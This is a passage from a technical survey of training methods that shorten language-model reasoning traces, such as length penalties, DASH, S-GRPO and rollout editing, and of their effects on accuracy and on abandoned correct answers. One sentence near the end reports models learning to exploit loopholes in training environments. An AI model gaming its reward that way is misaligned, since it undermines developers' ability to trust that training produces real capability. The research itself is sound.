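A correct response gets λ. A wrong response gets λ if λ is negative, and otherwise gets 0. The team multiplies this value by a weight and adds it to the usual reward for correctness.

Suppose a model gives three correct responses to a problem, with lengths of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. Their bonuses are 0.5 − 0 = +0.5, 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. An outcome reward alone would produce no update from this group because all three responses are correct, but adding the bonus makes the shortest response more likely and the longest less likely. Length penalties are attractive mainly because they train the model to stop sooner on problems it always solves.

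Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only correct responses:

reward = 1 − α × s((length − mean) ÷ standard deviation) if correct, 0 if wrong

The mean and standard deviation are those of the correct responses to the same problem. The logistic function s keeps the penalty between 0 and α, and α is below 1, so even a very long correct response scores higher than a wrong one.

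Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put a token budget in the prompt ("Think for 2,000 tokens", for example) and train the model to keep to it. They use two rewards, one for hitting the budget exactly and one for staying within it:

L1-Exact reward = (1 if correct, 0 if not) − α × |budget − length|

L1-Max reward = α × (budget − length) + 0.5, limited to between 0 and 1, if correct; 0 if wrong

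The L1 paper sets α to 0.0003 in its first formula. The table applies all the rules to the same three correct responses. It uses an α of 0.2 for Arora and Zanette's rule, and a budget of 4,000 tokens and an α of 0.0003 for both L1 formulas.

| Length | Kimi bonus | Arora and Zanette's reward | L1-Exact reward | L1-Max reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +0.5 | 0.95 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.5 |
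| 6,000 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0 |

(The last row is hypothetical for L1, whose training limited responses to about 4,000 tokens.)

L1-Exact can reward overthinking. A model that has solved the problem after 2,000 tokens gains 0.6 in reward by continuing to a target of 4,000, if it keeps its answer. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words linked to self-correction and verification were about twice as frequent in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. L1-Max removes the incentive to fill the budget.

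The choice of algorithm can matter more than the size of the penalty. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it magnifies even tiny differences in length when every response is correct. Under both the Kimi rule and Arora and Zanette's rule, the three responses above would get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, whatever the weight or α. Arora and Zanette noticed this problem and left out the division. When they tried including it, response length and accuracy both fell sharply during training. The Kimi Team's algorithm also leaves it out, but other teams have combined the Kimi bonus with GRPO.

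### Accuracy and savings

Arora and Zanette trained two distilled models for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems. With α at 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter model's responses on MATH-500 shrank from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1 point. With α at 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 shrank from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2 points.

Responses also became shorter when α was 0, so the penalty didn't cause all of that saving. The team suggests that its training problems may have been too easy, which would fit the idea that easy problems indirectly limit length. Compared with the run at α = 0, a penalty of 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME.

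They also prove that the best possible model under their reward is as accurate as the best possible model under an ordinary outcome reward. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution over its responses and that every problem has a correct response. Under these assumptions, both models are always right and never abandon a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about real models, which sometimes do.

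Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that missed its requested length by about 3% on average in mathematics. L1-Exact was about 1 point less accurate than the same model trained without length control, and L1-Max matched that model's accuracy. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the budget, so smaller budgets led to fewer correct answers. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial developer's training with both rewards, using budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

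Arora and Zanette write that their model learns to recognise when it has found the correct answer and to stop there. Their results are consistent with this, but also with a model that reasons more briefly throughout.

### Why a repair costs as much as a reversal

A length penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so a 2,000-token recheck receives the same penalty whether it repairs a wrong answer or overturns a right one. The outcome reward still distinguishes the two cases, but the penalty discourages rechecking in general.

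The earlier formula for the average push towards rechecking shows by how much. Suppose rechecking lowers the reward by c because of its length, and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones:

push = w(1 − w) × [(1 − p)g − pf − c]

Here w is the probability of rechecking, p is the share of first answers that are right, g is the repair rate and f is the overturn rate. Training encourages rechecking only if p is below (g − c)/(f + g). With the earlier repair rate of 20% and overturn rate of 2%, a penalty of c = 0.05 lowers this threshold from 91% to 68%.

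A model whose first answers are right 80% of the time might, on 1,000 problems, correct 40 wrong answers by rechecking and overturn 16 right ones. That is a net gain of 24 answers, or 0.024 per problem. A length penalty of 0.05 for rechecking would outweigh this gain, so training would discourage rechecking even though it improves accuracy. If the model stopped rechecking altogether, it would keep the 16 right answers but lose the 40 corrections, and the penalty would look like a success if only abandonment were measured.

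Applying the length penalty only to correct responses doesn't solve the problem. It lowers the reward for a successful repair, which makes the response longer, but adds no penalty for abandoning a correct answer, since a response that ends in a wrong answer scores 0 at any length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) does note that this design can make training more stable, for reasons that were still unclear.

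The penalty also applies to everything before the first answer. Wei and colleagues warn that a simple length penalty may suppress useful thinking. *ExpThink* (2026) tested one setting in which this happened. Wrong answers received a reward of zero, so short wrong answers were not penalized. Within 100 steps, responses shrank from about 7,600 tokens to fewer than 500, and accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from about 55% to below 35%. Arora and Zanette also gave wrong answers a reward of zero but saw no such collapse, so the risk depends on the rest of the training method.

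*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared a penalty on the whole response with one aimed at steps that contribute little. The whole-response penalty shortened traces quickly, but accuracy stayed noticeably lower. The paper attributes this to compressing the reasoning indiscriminately.

In their comparison of response lengths, Nohara and colleagues included two of the other methods meant to soften the penalty. One adjusts the penalty to the model's accuracy on each problem. The other gives shorter correct responses more weight but, unlike the Kimi rule, never gives a correct response negative credit.

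### When reflection disappears from easy problems

Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) show in *REA-RL* that a length reward can make a model reflect less often. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B using GRPO with the Kimi length reward, and measured the average number of tokens between words such as "wait", "but" and "check". The average grew from 105 to 814 on GSM8K but hardly changed on AIME 2024, going from 85 to 99.

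The way GRPO magnifies length differences may explain why the harm was greatest on easy problems. The team trained only on problems that the model had solved at least once in four attempts. In a similar sample, the model had solved about 63% of such problems on all four attempts. On those problems, only length would have separated the responses, so GRPO would have applied the penalty at full strength.

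To stop reflection from vanishing, Deng and colleagues added a second reward:

reflection reward = the smaller of 0 and (D ÷ D₀.₂ − 1)

D is the number of reflection words per token, counting a cluster of them as one. D₀.₂ is the 20th percentile of D across training responses, or about one reflection word per 225 tokens. A response with one such word every 450 tokens gets −0.5, while a response at or above the threshold gets 0, so adding more "waits" beyond that point doesn't increase the reward. The team also changed the length reward so that wrong answers were no longer rewarded for being short.

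They also trained a small "reflection model" to find where a response first states its answer. During training, this model cut responses at that point, the main model completed them, and GRPO compared the shortened versions with the originals. The table shows results with a 16,000-token limit. Accuracy and length are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per reflection word, GSM8K |
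|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 80.4% | 100% | 91.7% | 105 |
| Correctness reward only | 81.2% | 102% | 92.9% | 98 |
| With the Kimi bonus | 76.9% | 57% | 86.0% | 814 |
| With the revised length reward and reflection reward | 82.1% | 72% | 92.7% | 142 |
| With both rewards and the reflection model | 80.7% | 64% | 90.0% | 151 |

The last version used 36% fewer tokens with no loss of average accuracy, though its GSM8K accuracy was still 1.7 points below the original. The reflection reward seems to have protected accuracy more than the change to the length reward did, since GSM8K accuracy stayed at 86.1% with the revised length reward alone.

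Most of the 5.7-point drop under the Kimi bonus probably came from worse first answers rather than from the loss of rechecking. The original model's accuracy was close to the break-even point, so removing rechecks should lower it only slightly. In the team's example of a failure, the model used only 103 tokens for thinking, made a mistake while planning its solution, and did not correct it. Deng and colleagues also found that accuracy began to fall once responses were shorter than 70% of their original length, which they interpret as the point where the model began to drop meaningful steps.

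Reflection words often appear before a model has found an answer. When the team cut the original model's traces at the first sentence that began with such a word, average accuracy fell from 80.4% to 38.7%. The reflection reward may therefore help as much by preserving the search for an answer as by preserving checks on it. Because it only counts words, it rewards needless checks as well as useful ones.

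### Adjusting the penalty to difficulty

If rechecking is worth more on hard problems, a penalty should arguably be lighter there. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called DiPO to achieve this. They had DeepSeek-V3 answer every training problem and took longer answers as a sign of greater difficulty, with a small addition if the answer was wrong. The resulting score runs from 0.2 to 1.8 and sets the penalty:

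penalty = min(0.5, length ÷ 9,000) × (difficulty + 0.8)

A correct response scores 1 minus the penalty, a wrong one −0.2 minus the penalty, and a response with no readable answer −1.

As printed, this formula penalises long responses more on hard problems than on easy ones, which is the opposite of what the team intends. A 4,000-token response gets a penalty of 0.44 on the easiest problems and 1.16 on the hardest. On the hardest problems, a correct response of 4,500 tokens or more scores −0.30, while a wrong response of 200 tokens scores −0.26. Training with this formula could therefore favour a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

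DiPO nevertheless shortened responses most on easy problems. The 8-billion-parameter model in the table is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.6% | 94.3% | 1,097 | 363 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 87.8% | 92.2% | 3,187 | 1,355 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 26.7% | 43.3% | 7,442 | 5,950 |
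| 8B, GSM8K | 93.9% | 93.8% | 1,726 | 495 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 81.6% | 83.4% | 3,895 | 1,360 |
| 8B, AIME 2025 | 16.7% | 30.0% | 7,633 | 6,158 |

The difficulty score may have contributed little to this pattern. Arora and Zanette's penalty, which has no such score, also shortened responses far more on GSM8K than on AIME. Wan and colleagues tested the effect of removing several DiPO components, but the difficulty score wasn't one of them.

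The accuracy gains on AIME probably come from responses finishing within the token limit. All the tests cut responses off at about 8,000 tokens, and the original models' responses averaged nearly that length, so many of them must have ended without an answer. A prompt that gave Qwen3-4B a token budget raised its AIME score to 40.0% without any training. DiPO was also unstable. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at about 94.5% after 20 steps, fell to about 92% by step 60, where the team stopped, and dropped sharply right after that.

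DiPO gives a rare indication of which part of a trace a penalty removes. It reports how far into each response the correct answer first appeared, which for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500 was 31% of the way through before training and 51% after. Multiplying by the average lengths gives rough estimates of 990 tokens before the first correct answer and 2,200 after it in the original model, compared with 700 and 660 in the trained one. The penalty therefore cut about 70% of the text after the first correct answer, but also about 30% of the text before it. The same measurements could have shown how many responses reached the correct answer and then lost it, but DiPO doesn't report that number.

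### Counting lost answers before and after

Deng and colleagues ran a test that comes close to measuring abandonment. They gave a larger model the correct answers and had it find where each trace first reached the correct answer. They then cut the trace there and made the original model finish. If a model often abandons correct answers, these cuts should raise its accuracy.

On average, the cuts lowered accuracy slightly, from 80.4% to 79.8% before training and from 80.7% to 79.5% after training with both rewards and the reflection model. But on AIME 2024, they raised the untrained model's accuracy by 3.3 points and lowered the trained model's by 0.4. This could mean that training left fewer abandoned answers for the cuts to recover. However, 3.3 points is only eight responses out of 240, and some of the recovered responses had found the answer and then run out of tokens. The cuts also turned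 some correct responses wrong, so the change in accuracy doesn't measure how often the model abandoned a correct answer. The team didn't report this test for the model trained with the Kimi bonus alone.

Evidence from other ways of shortening traces is mixed. Caldarella and colleagues found that early stopping reduced waste but not harm, though it is applied to a finished model and doesn't change what the model has learned. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) provides the clearest before-and-after count, but for a penalty on words instead of length. The researchers penalised a list of "overthinking markers" in quantized models, which store their parameters with less precision to save memory, and counted the cases where a model reached the correct answer but failed to commit to it.

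In one heavily quantized model, these cases fell from 64 to 34, while total errors fell from 168 to 143. Other errors rose only from 104 to 109, so the penalty seems to have caused few errors of other kinds. On GSM8K, the same kind of error fell from 344 to 237 across three quantized models. Penalising random words instead could increase these errors, which suggests that the choice of words mattered.

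This result supports penalties on particular behaviour more than penalties on length. Traces became only 4–28% shorter on average, a smaller reduction than most of the length penalties above produced. Failing to commit to an answer may also include never finishing. Heavily quantized models overthink more than ordinary ones, and in the unquantized models the same penalty shortened traces by 6–10%.

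Reducing the number of reflection words doesn't necessarily reduce the number of abandoned answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of the model meant to answer without long reasoning. In training, correct responses earned less reward if they contained words such as "wait" and "actually". Responses to mathematics problems then averaged 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The report doesn't give the number of correct answers that the model reached and then changed in either run.

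## Does rewarding early correct answers work better?

Rewarding early correct answers can shorten traces by roughly 20–60% with little loss of accuracy. In the few direct comparisons, it preserved accuracy better than ordinary length penalties did. Two of the methods target abandonment directly by penalising the part of a trace that overturns a correct answer and protecting the part that leads to it. Neither team reports whether its model then abandoned fewer correct answers.

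### Crediting each change of answer

Lee and colleagues call their method DASH, for drift-aware advantage shaping. Unlike GRPO, it gives different parts of a rollout different advantages:

1. A program searches the trace for stated answers, such as a boxed result or "the answer is X", and compares each with the known correct answer.
2. It cuts the trace into segments, each ending at a stated answer.
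3. A later segment that ends in a correct answer gets a positive advantage, even if the rollout as a whole fails. Repeated confirmations earn less and less, down to a minimum.
4. A later segment that ends in a wrong answer gets a negative advantage, which grows to as much as three times its starting size.
5. The text before the first stated answer gets a small positive advantage if the rollout found the correct answer and lost it. If the rollout never found it, this text gets none.

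The table applies these rules to the fence trace, whose answers are 5, 5 and then 4. It assumes the rollout's advantage is −1 and uses the settings from the main experiments.

| Part of the trace | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Lines 1 and 2, up to the first 5 | −1 | +0.1 |
| Line 3, which confirms 5 | −1 | +1 |
| Line 4, which changes the answer to 4 | −1 | −1, growing to −3 |

DASH penalises only the reversal, as intended, but it gives the redundant check in line 3 ten times as much credit as the reasoning that solved the problem. Lee and colleagues intend the first arrival at a correct answer to get full credit, but their formula treats everything before the first stated answer separately. Whether their code follows the intention or the formula, a check that confirms a correct answer always gets some positive credit, so DASH doesn't discourage redundant rechecking.

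DASH also changes the reward for a rollout that loses a correct answer:

reward = reward for a wrong answer + δ × (1 − share of the trace after the reversal)

The constant δ is small enough that such a rollout still scores below a correct one. With this partial credit, a group can produce an update even if every rollout ends wrong, as long as some of them had reached the right answer.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia on 16,500 mathematics problems. They compared DASH with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a "brevity bonus", which gives the shortest correct response the largest extra reward. The table shows percentage accuracy.

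| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO with brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.88 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

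DASH added 0.5 points to GRPO and 1.3 to Dr. GRPO. Switching from GRPO to Dr. GRPO added 1.2 points without dividing the trace.

The AIME 2025 results are awkward for the theory. According to Lee and colleagues, models drift from right to wrong most often on this benchmark, so DASH should help most there. It added 1.8 points to GRPO but cost Dr. GRPO 2.8. (The paper's text claims a gain of 4.7 points over the original model on AIME 2025, but its table shows gains of only 1.1 and 1.4.)

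Tests on two other models were more encouraging. Compared with GRPO alone, DASH raised average accuracy by 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and by 4.1 points for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The team didn't compare DASH with Dr. GRPO on these models.

It isn't clear which part of DASH produces the gains. When Lee and colleagues removed the partial credit, the Nvidia model's average fell from 57.5% to 54.6%, which is lower than before any training. Removing the growing penalty instead lowered it to 55.3%. All four versions with one component missing scored below ordinary GRPO. Either the components work only in combination, or the half-point advantage over GRPO is partly chance.

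### Better recovery from wrong answers

Lee and colleagues also found that, on AIME, models trained with DASH often recovered from a wrong intermediate answer more reliably than those trained without it. Their correct traces averaged 0.92 passages in which the model identified and resolved a contradiction, compared with 0.47 for models trained with GRPO.

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO reduced explicit changes of approach from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while average length stayed the same. The drop seems to be an improvement because these changes were over four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. The paper calls them "abandonment", but a model can change approach without giving up a correct answer.

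Phrases such as "that can't be right" became 13% more common. Lee and colleagues interpret this as better error detection, and in one geometry problem the model used a contradiction to find its mistake. But on AIME 2025, these phrases became a third more common while accuracy fell.

Better recovery from wrong answers implies a higher repair rate, but DASH was designed mainly to lower the overturn rate. The paper doesn't report the overturn rate before or after training.

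Other methods assign credit to individual steps without relying on stated answers. *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) rewards each step by the change in average accuracy from one step to the next, so a step that overturns a correct answer should lose credit. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* gives a step positive credit only if it raises the model's confidence in the correct answer higher than at any earlier step. Unlike under DASH, a redundant check would usually earn nothing.

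### Learning from a shortened copy

Wei and colleagues, who blame GRPO for rewarding whatever follows the answer in a successful rollout, propose "dynamic rollout editing". It adds a shortened copy of a rollout to the same GRPO group:

1. A program finds the first sentence by which it can extract the correct answer.
2. Starting there, it adds the words "Final Answer" after each sentence in turn and lets the model finish. The stopping point is the first place where the model gives the correct answer and closes its reasoning.
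3. The program keeps the trace up to that point, deletes the rest and has the model write a new final response.
4. If the new response is correct, the copy joins the group. Otherwise an unedited copy takes its place.
5. An accepted copy scores 1, any other correct rollout scores 0, and a wrong one scores −1.

Step 2 is needed because the right answer may first appear in the middle of a calculation, before the model is ready to stop.

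Each group contains four original rollouts and four copies. Suppose two of the original rollouts for the fence problem reach 5, recheck it and keep it, a third reaches 5 but changes it to 4, and the fourth never reaches 5. The eight scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.87.

| Original rollout | Original's advantage | Copy's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 5, rechecks, keeps 5 (two rollouts) | 0 | +1.15 |
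| Reaches 5, rechecks, changes it to 4 | −1.15 | +1.15 |
| Never reaches 5 (copied unchanged) | −1.15 | −1.15 |

With an outcome reward, GRPO would have given +1 to both rollouts that contain a redundant check. Here they get 0, and only the copies that stop get positive credit. The method also works on problems that the model always solves, where GRPO gives no update. If all four originals are correct and all four copies are accepted, the originals get −1 and the copies get +1.

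An original rollout and its edited copy begin with the same reasoning, so a negative advantage for the original would also penalise the steps that found the answer. Wei and colleagues therefore leave this shared beginning out of the original's loss, so the rollout that changes 5 to 4 is penalised only for the text after the stopping point. They also adjust GRPO's limit on update size. The model would rarely have written the copy's new ending itself, so the usual limit could cancel the credit for that ending.

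The team trained three Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy and reasoning tokens on GPQA, a programming benchmark and three years of AIME. The length bonus comes from *Kimi k1.5*.

| Training | 4B accuracy | 4B tokens | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens | 30B accuracy | 30B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 71.8% | 17,407 | 63.6% | 13,609 | 80.8% | 14,572 |
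| GRPO | 71.5% | 16,739 | 63.1% | 13,365 | 78.7% | 13,238 |
| GRPO with length bonus | 70.5% | 17,051 | 62.6% | 13,030 | 79.1% | 13,710 |
| Dynamic rollout editing | 72.2% | 12,545 | 63.9% | 10,572 | 79.8% | 10,979 |

Traces became 22–28% shorter, and accuracy stayed within a point of the original model's. The savings were smaller in programming, at 8–17%.

The comparison of lengths favours the new method because Wei and colleagues used trace length to choose which version of the model to evaluate. They took the first version whose average trace on a validation set was shorter than the length the original model needed to reach a correct answer. They trained the other methods for a fixed 100 steps, or until just before training collapsed.

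This selection rule means the chosen model must also have reached its first correct answer sooner, at least on the validation set, because a correct answer can't first appear after the trace ends. The method therefore shortened the search for an answer as well as the rechecking, though on selected AIME 2024 problems, most of the reduction came after the first correct answer.

Removing the test of the stopping point lowered accuracy and made the final responses longer, probably because the model finished its reasoning in those responses. When the penalty also applied to the shared beginning, the reasoning before the first correct answer shrank the most, and accuracy later fell. These results are good evidence that a method for reducing overthinking needs to protect the reasoning that finds the answer.

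During training, the program produced an accepted edit for 87% of sampled rollouts. Some of those rollouts may have reached the right answer and then ended with a wrong one, and their edits would directly train the model not to abandon correct answers. Wei and colleagues don't report how many such rollouts there were.

Two related methods keep the full rollout but reduce the credit for text after the first correct answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a separate model to locate that answer, then lowers the advantage of the text after it. *Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) lowers the reward as the share of the response after the first correct answer grows, but only if the final answer is correct, so a response that abandons a correct answer gets no extra penalty. The same is true of a length penalty applied only to correct responses.

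### Paying more for earlier exits

*S-GRPO* (Dai, Yang and Si, 2025) compares several stopping points within one trace. The model writes a full trace, and the program cuts it at eight random points. At each cut, the program inserts "Time is limited, stop thinking and start answering", and the model answers. The first correct answer along the trace gets a reward of 1, the next correct one gets 1/2, the next 1/4 and so on. Wrong answers get 0.

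In a simpler case with four cuts, the forced answers to the fence problem are 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the full trace ends with 4.

| Exit | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 4 | 0 | −0.35 |
| Second cut | 5 | 1 | +0.65 |
| Third cut | 5 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
| Fourth cut | 5 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Full trace | 4 | 0 | −0.35 |

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean of 0.35. Stopping at the second cut gets the most credit, and stopping at the fourth gets a small penalty even though the answer is right.

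Dai and colleagues tested S-GRPO against Arora and Zanette's length penalty. The table shows averages over GPQA and four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: length penalty | Accuracy: S-GRPO | Tokens: original | Tokens: length penalty | Tokens: S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 70.0% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 9,147 | 3,700 | 3,556 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 80.4% | 77.2% | 81.1% | 5,727 | 3,699 | 3,253 |
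| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 82.6% | 84.3% | 8,293 | 4,914 | 4,922 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% | 7,251 | 4,604 | 4,322 |

S-GRPO shortened responses by 40–61%. Models trained with it were 1.3 to 3.8 points more accurate than those trained with the length penalty, and their responses were about the same length or shorter. This is the clearest comparison in favour of rewarding early correct answers. But the 7-billion-parameter model's large accuracy gain is weak evidence for early stopping, because ordinary GRPO raised that model's accuracy almost as much, to 76.0%.

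Rewards need to favor earlier correct answers to shorten responses, but giving later correct answers no reward lowered accuracy on hard problems. Rewarding only the earliest correct exit reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.3% to 69.6% and made its average response only 11% shorter. When every correct exit earned a reward of 1, responses were about as long as the original model's.

Wei and colleagues couldn't reproduce these savings. In their runs with S-GRPO, traces became 4–9% longer than the original models', accuracy fell slightly, and training sometimes collapsed. Both teams tested Qwen3-8B but trained on different problems. The published results don't show what caused the disagreement.

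### Adding short, confident rollouts

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, keep the ordinary outcome reward and change some of the rollouts. Their method, SAGE-RL, generates two of the eight rollouts in each group through a search:

1. Keep two partial traces, and have the model propose four possible next steps for each.
2. Of the eight results, keep the two with the highest average log-probability per token. These are the ones in which the model is most confident.
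3. Repeat, and save a trace when it closes its reasoning.

The other six rollouts come from ordinary sampling. The search tends to find traces that are shorter and more often correct than ordinary ones, so GRPO reinforces them without an explicit reward for being short. Unlike DASH and dynamic rollout editing, SAGE-RL doesn't need to locate the first correct answer.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

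| Benchmark | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: SAGE-RL | Tokens: original | Tokens: GRPO | Tokens: SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 93.6% | 95.0% | 5,640 | 4,470 | 3,015 |
| AIME 2024 | 73.2% | 72.8% | 73.5% | 15,920 | 10,573 | 8,975 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 18,342 | 13,981 | 10,052 |
| OlympiadBench | 46.6% | 45.1% | 45.4% | 11,707 | 7,512 | 5,972 |

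Responses were 44–49% shorter than the original model's. GRPO alone accounted for over half of the reduction on every benchmark except MATH-500. Accuracy changed little, with small losses on AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench.

SAGE-RL also did better than Arora and Zanette's length penalty on MATH-500. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model scored 93.0% with an average of 2,141 tokens under SAGE-RL, compared with 89.8% and 2,408 tokens under the length penalty. The search increased the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 27.1 to 30.2 hours.

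Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models implicitly know when to stop. Their results show that the traces to which a model assigns the highest probability tend to be short and correct, but not that the model recognises a correct answer. After training, a larger share of correct responses ended as soon as they reached the answer. But this measurement excluded wrong responses, so it left out every case where the model reached a correct answer and then abandoned it.

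### Stopping without the answer key

All these methods use the correct answer during training, but the model has to decide when to stop without access to it. As with trimmed examples, the model may learn to stop after wrong answers too.

A rough calculation shows how strongly the scores in dynamic rollout editing could favour stopping. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, f the overturn rate and g the repair rate. Stopping scores 1 on a right answer and −1 on a wrong one. Rechecking scores 0 if it keeps a right answer and up to 1 if it repairs a wrong one, since the repaired trace can have an edited copy too. It scores −1 if the answer ends up wrong. Stopping then has the higher average score when

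p(1 + f) > 2(1 − p)g

With the earlier overturn rate of 2% and repair rate of 20%, this is true whenever p is above about 28%, but rechecking would improve accuracy whenever p is below 91%. S-GRPO uses rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −1, which produces the same threshold. DASH avoids this problem because it has no bonus for stopping, but it doesn't shorten traces.

The calculation assumes that the model has no information about whether its answer is right. Accuracy mostly held up in the experiments, so the models probably either had some such information, at least on mathematics, or skipped few useful rechecks.

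Attempts to predict when a model should stop reasoning show how it might learn the wrong cue. *DyCon* (2026) trained a small network to detect when a reasoning model had passed its first correct answer. The network often learned to respond to phrases such as "Final answer" and "In conclusion" instead, which could make it stop the model too early. A stable answer is not always a safe cue either, because a model may give the same wrong answer at several consecutive steps while still exploring the problem (*Stop When Reasoning Converges*, 2026).

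*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods that cut short a trained model's reasoning. On mathematics and science questions, the open model gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with full reasoning. Stopping at the best of 12 fixed lengths for each question, which requires the answer key, would have raised this to 89.4%. None of the ten methods scored above 82.4%, and the one that matched it saved few tokens. These methods don't change the model's training but, like rewarding early correct answers, they require recognising when it is safe to stop.

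### Lucky answers and wrong labels

Rewarding early correct answers can also reward lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions. S-GRPO would give the full reward to the first lucky guess and at most half to an answer that the model later worked out properly. Dynamic rollout editing offers more protection because the correct answer has to appear in the trace, at the stopping point and again in the new response.

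An early correct answer may rest on weak reasoning even when it isn't a random guess. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model judge whether the shortened traces supported their answers, and it found weaker justification in some correct cases. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) treats early commitment to an answer as a sign of shortcut reasoning. It trained models with GRPO in settings that contained loopholes. The models learned to exploit the loopholes but lost reasoning ability. Giving early answers a higher reward could further encourage such shortcuts.

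Finding the answers in a trace is another source of error. DASH searches for fixed word patterns, but *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that pattern matching produced many false positives when used to locate where an answer first appeared, and switched to a reasoning model instead.

A wrong label would reverse the credit DASH assigns. If the answer key for the fence problem listed 4, DASH would treat line 4 as a repair and reward the model for abandoning the right answer. It would also give line 3 a growing penalty for confirming the right answer.

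### Accuracy gains are not a count of saved answers

Some of the accuracy gains are too large to come from preventing abandonment alone. Zhou and colleagues found that stopping two small models at the ideal point would add only 1.8 to 2.5 points on MATH-500. The tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but DASH's 4.1-point gain for Phi-4-reasoning-plus probably comes partly from better first answers or from more responses finishing within the token limit.

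Accuracy can also stay flat when a model abandons fewer correct answers, if it corrects fewer wrong ones too, so researchers need to count abandonments and corrections separately. To assign credit during training, Lee and colleagues used a program that flags traces where the model states the correct answer but finishes with a wrong one. They could run the same program on the test traces.
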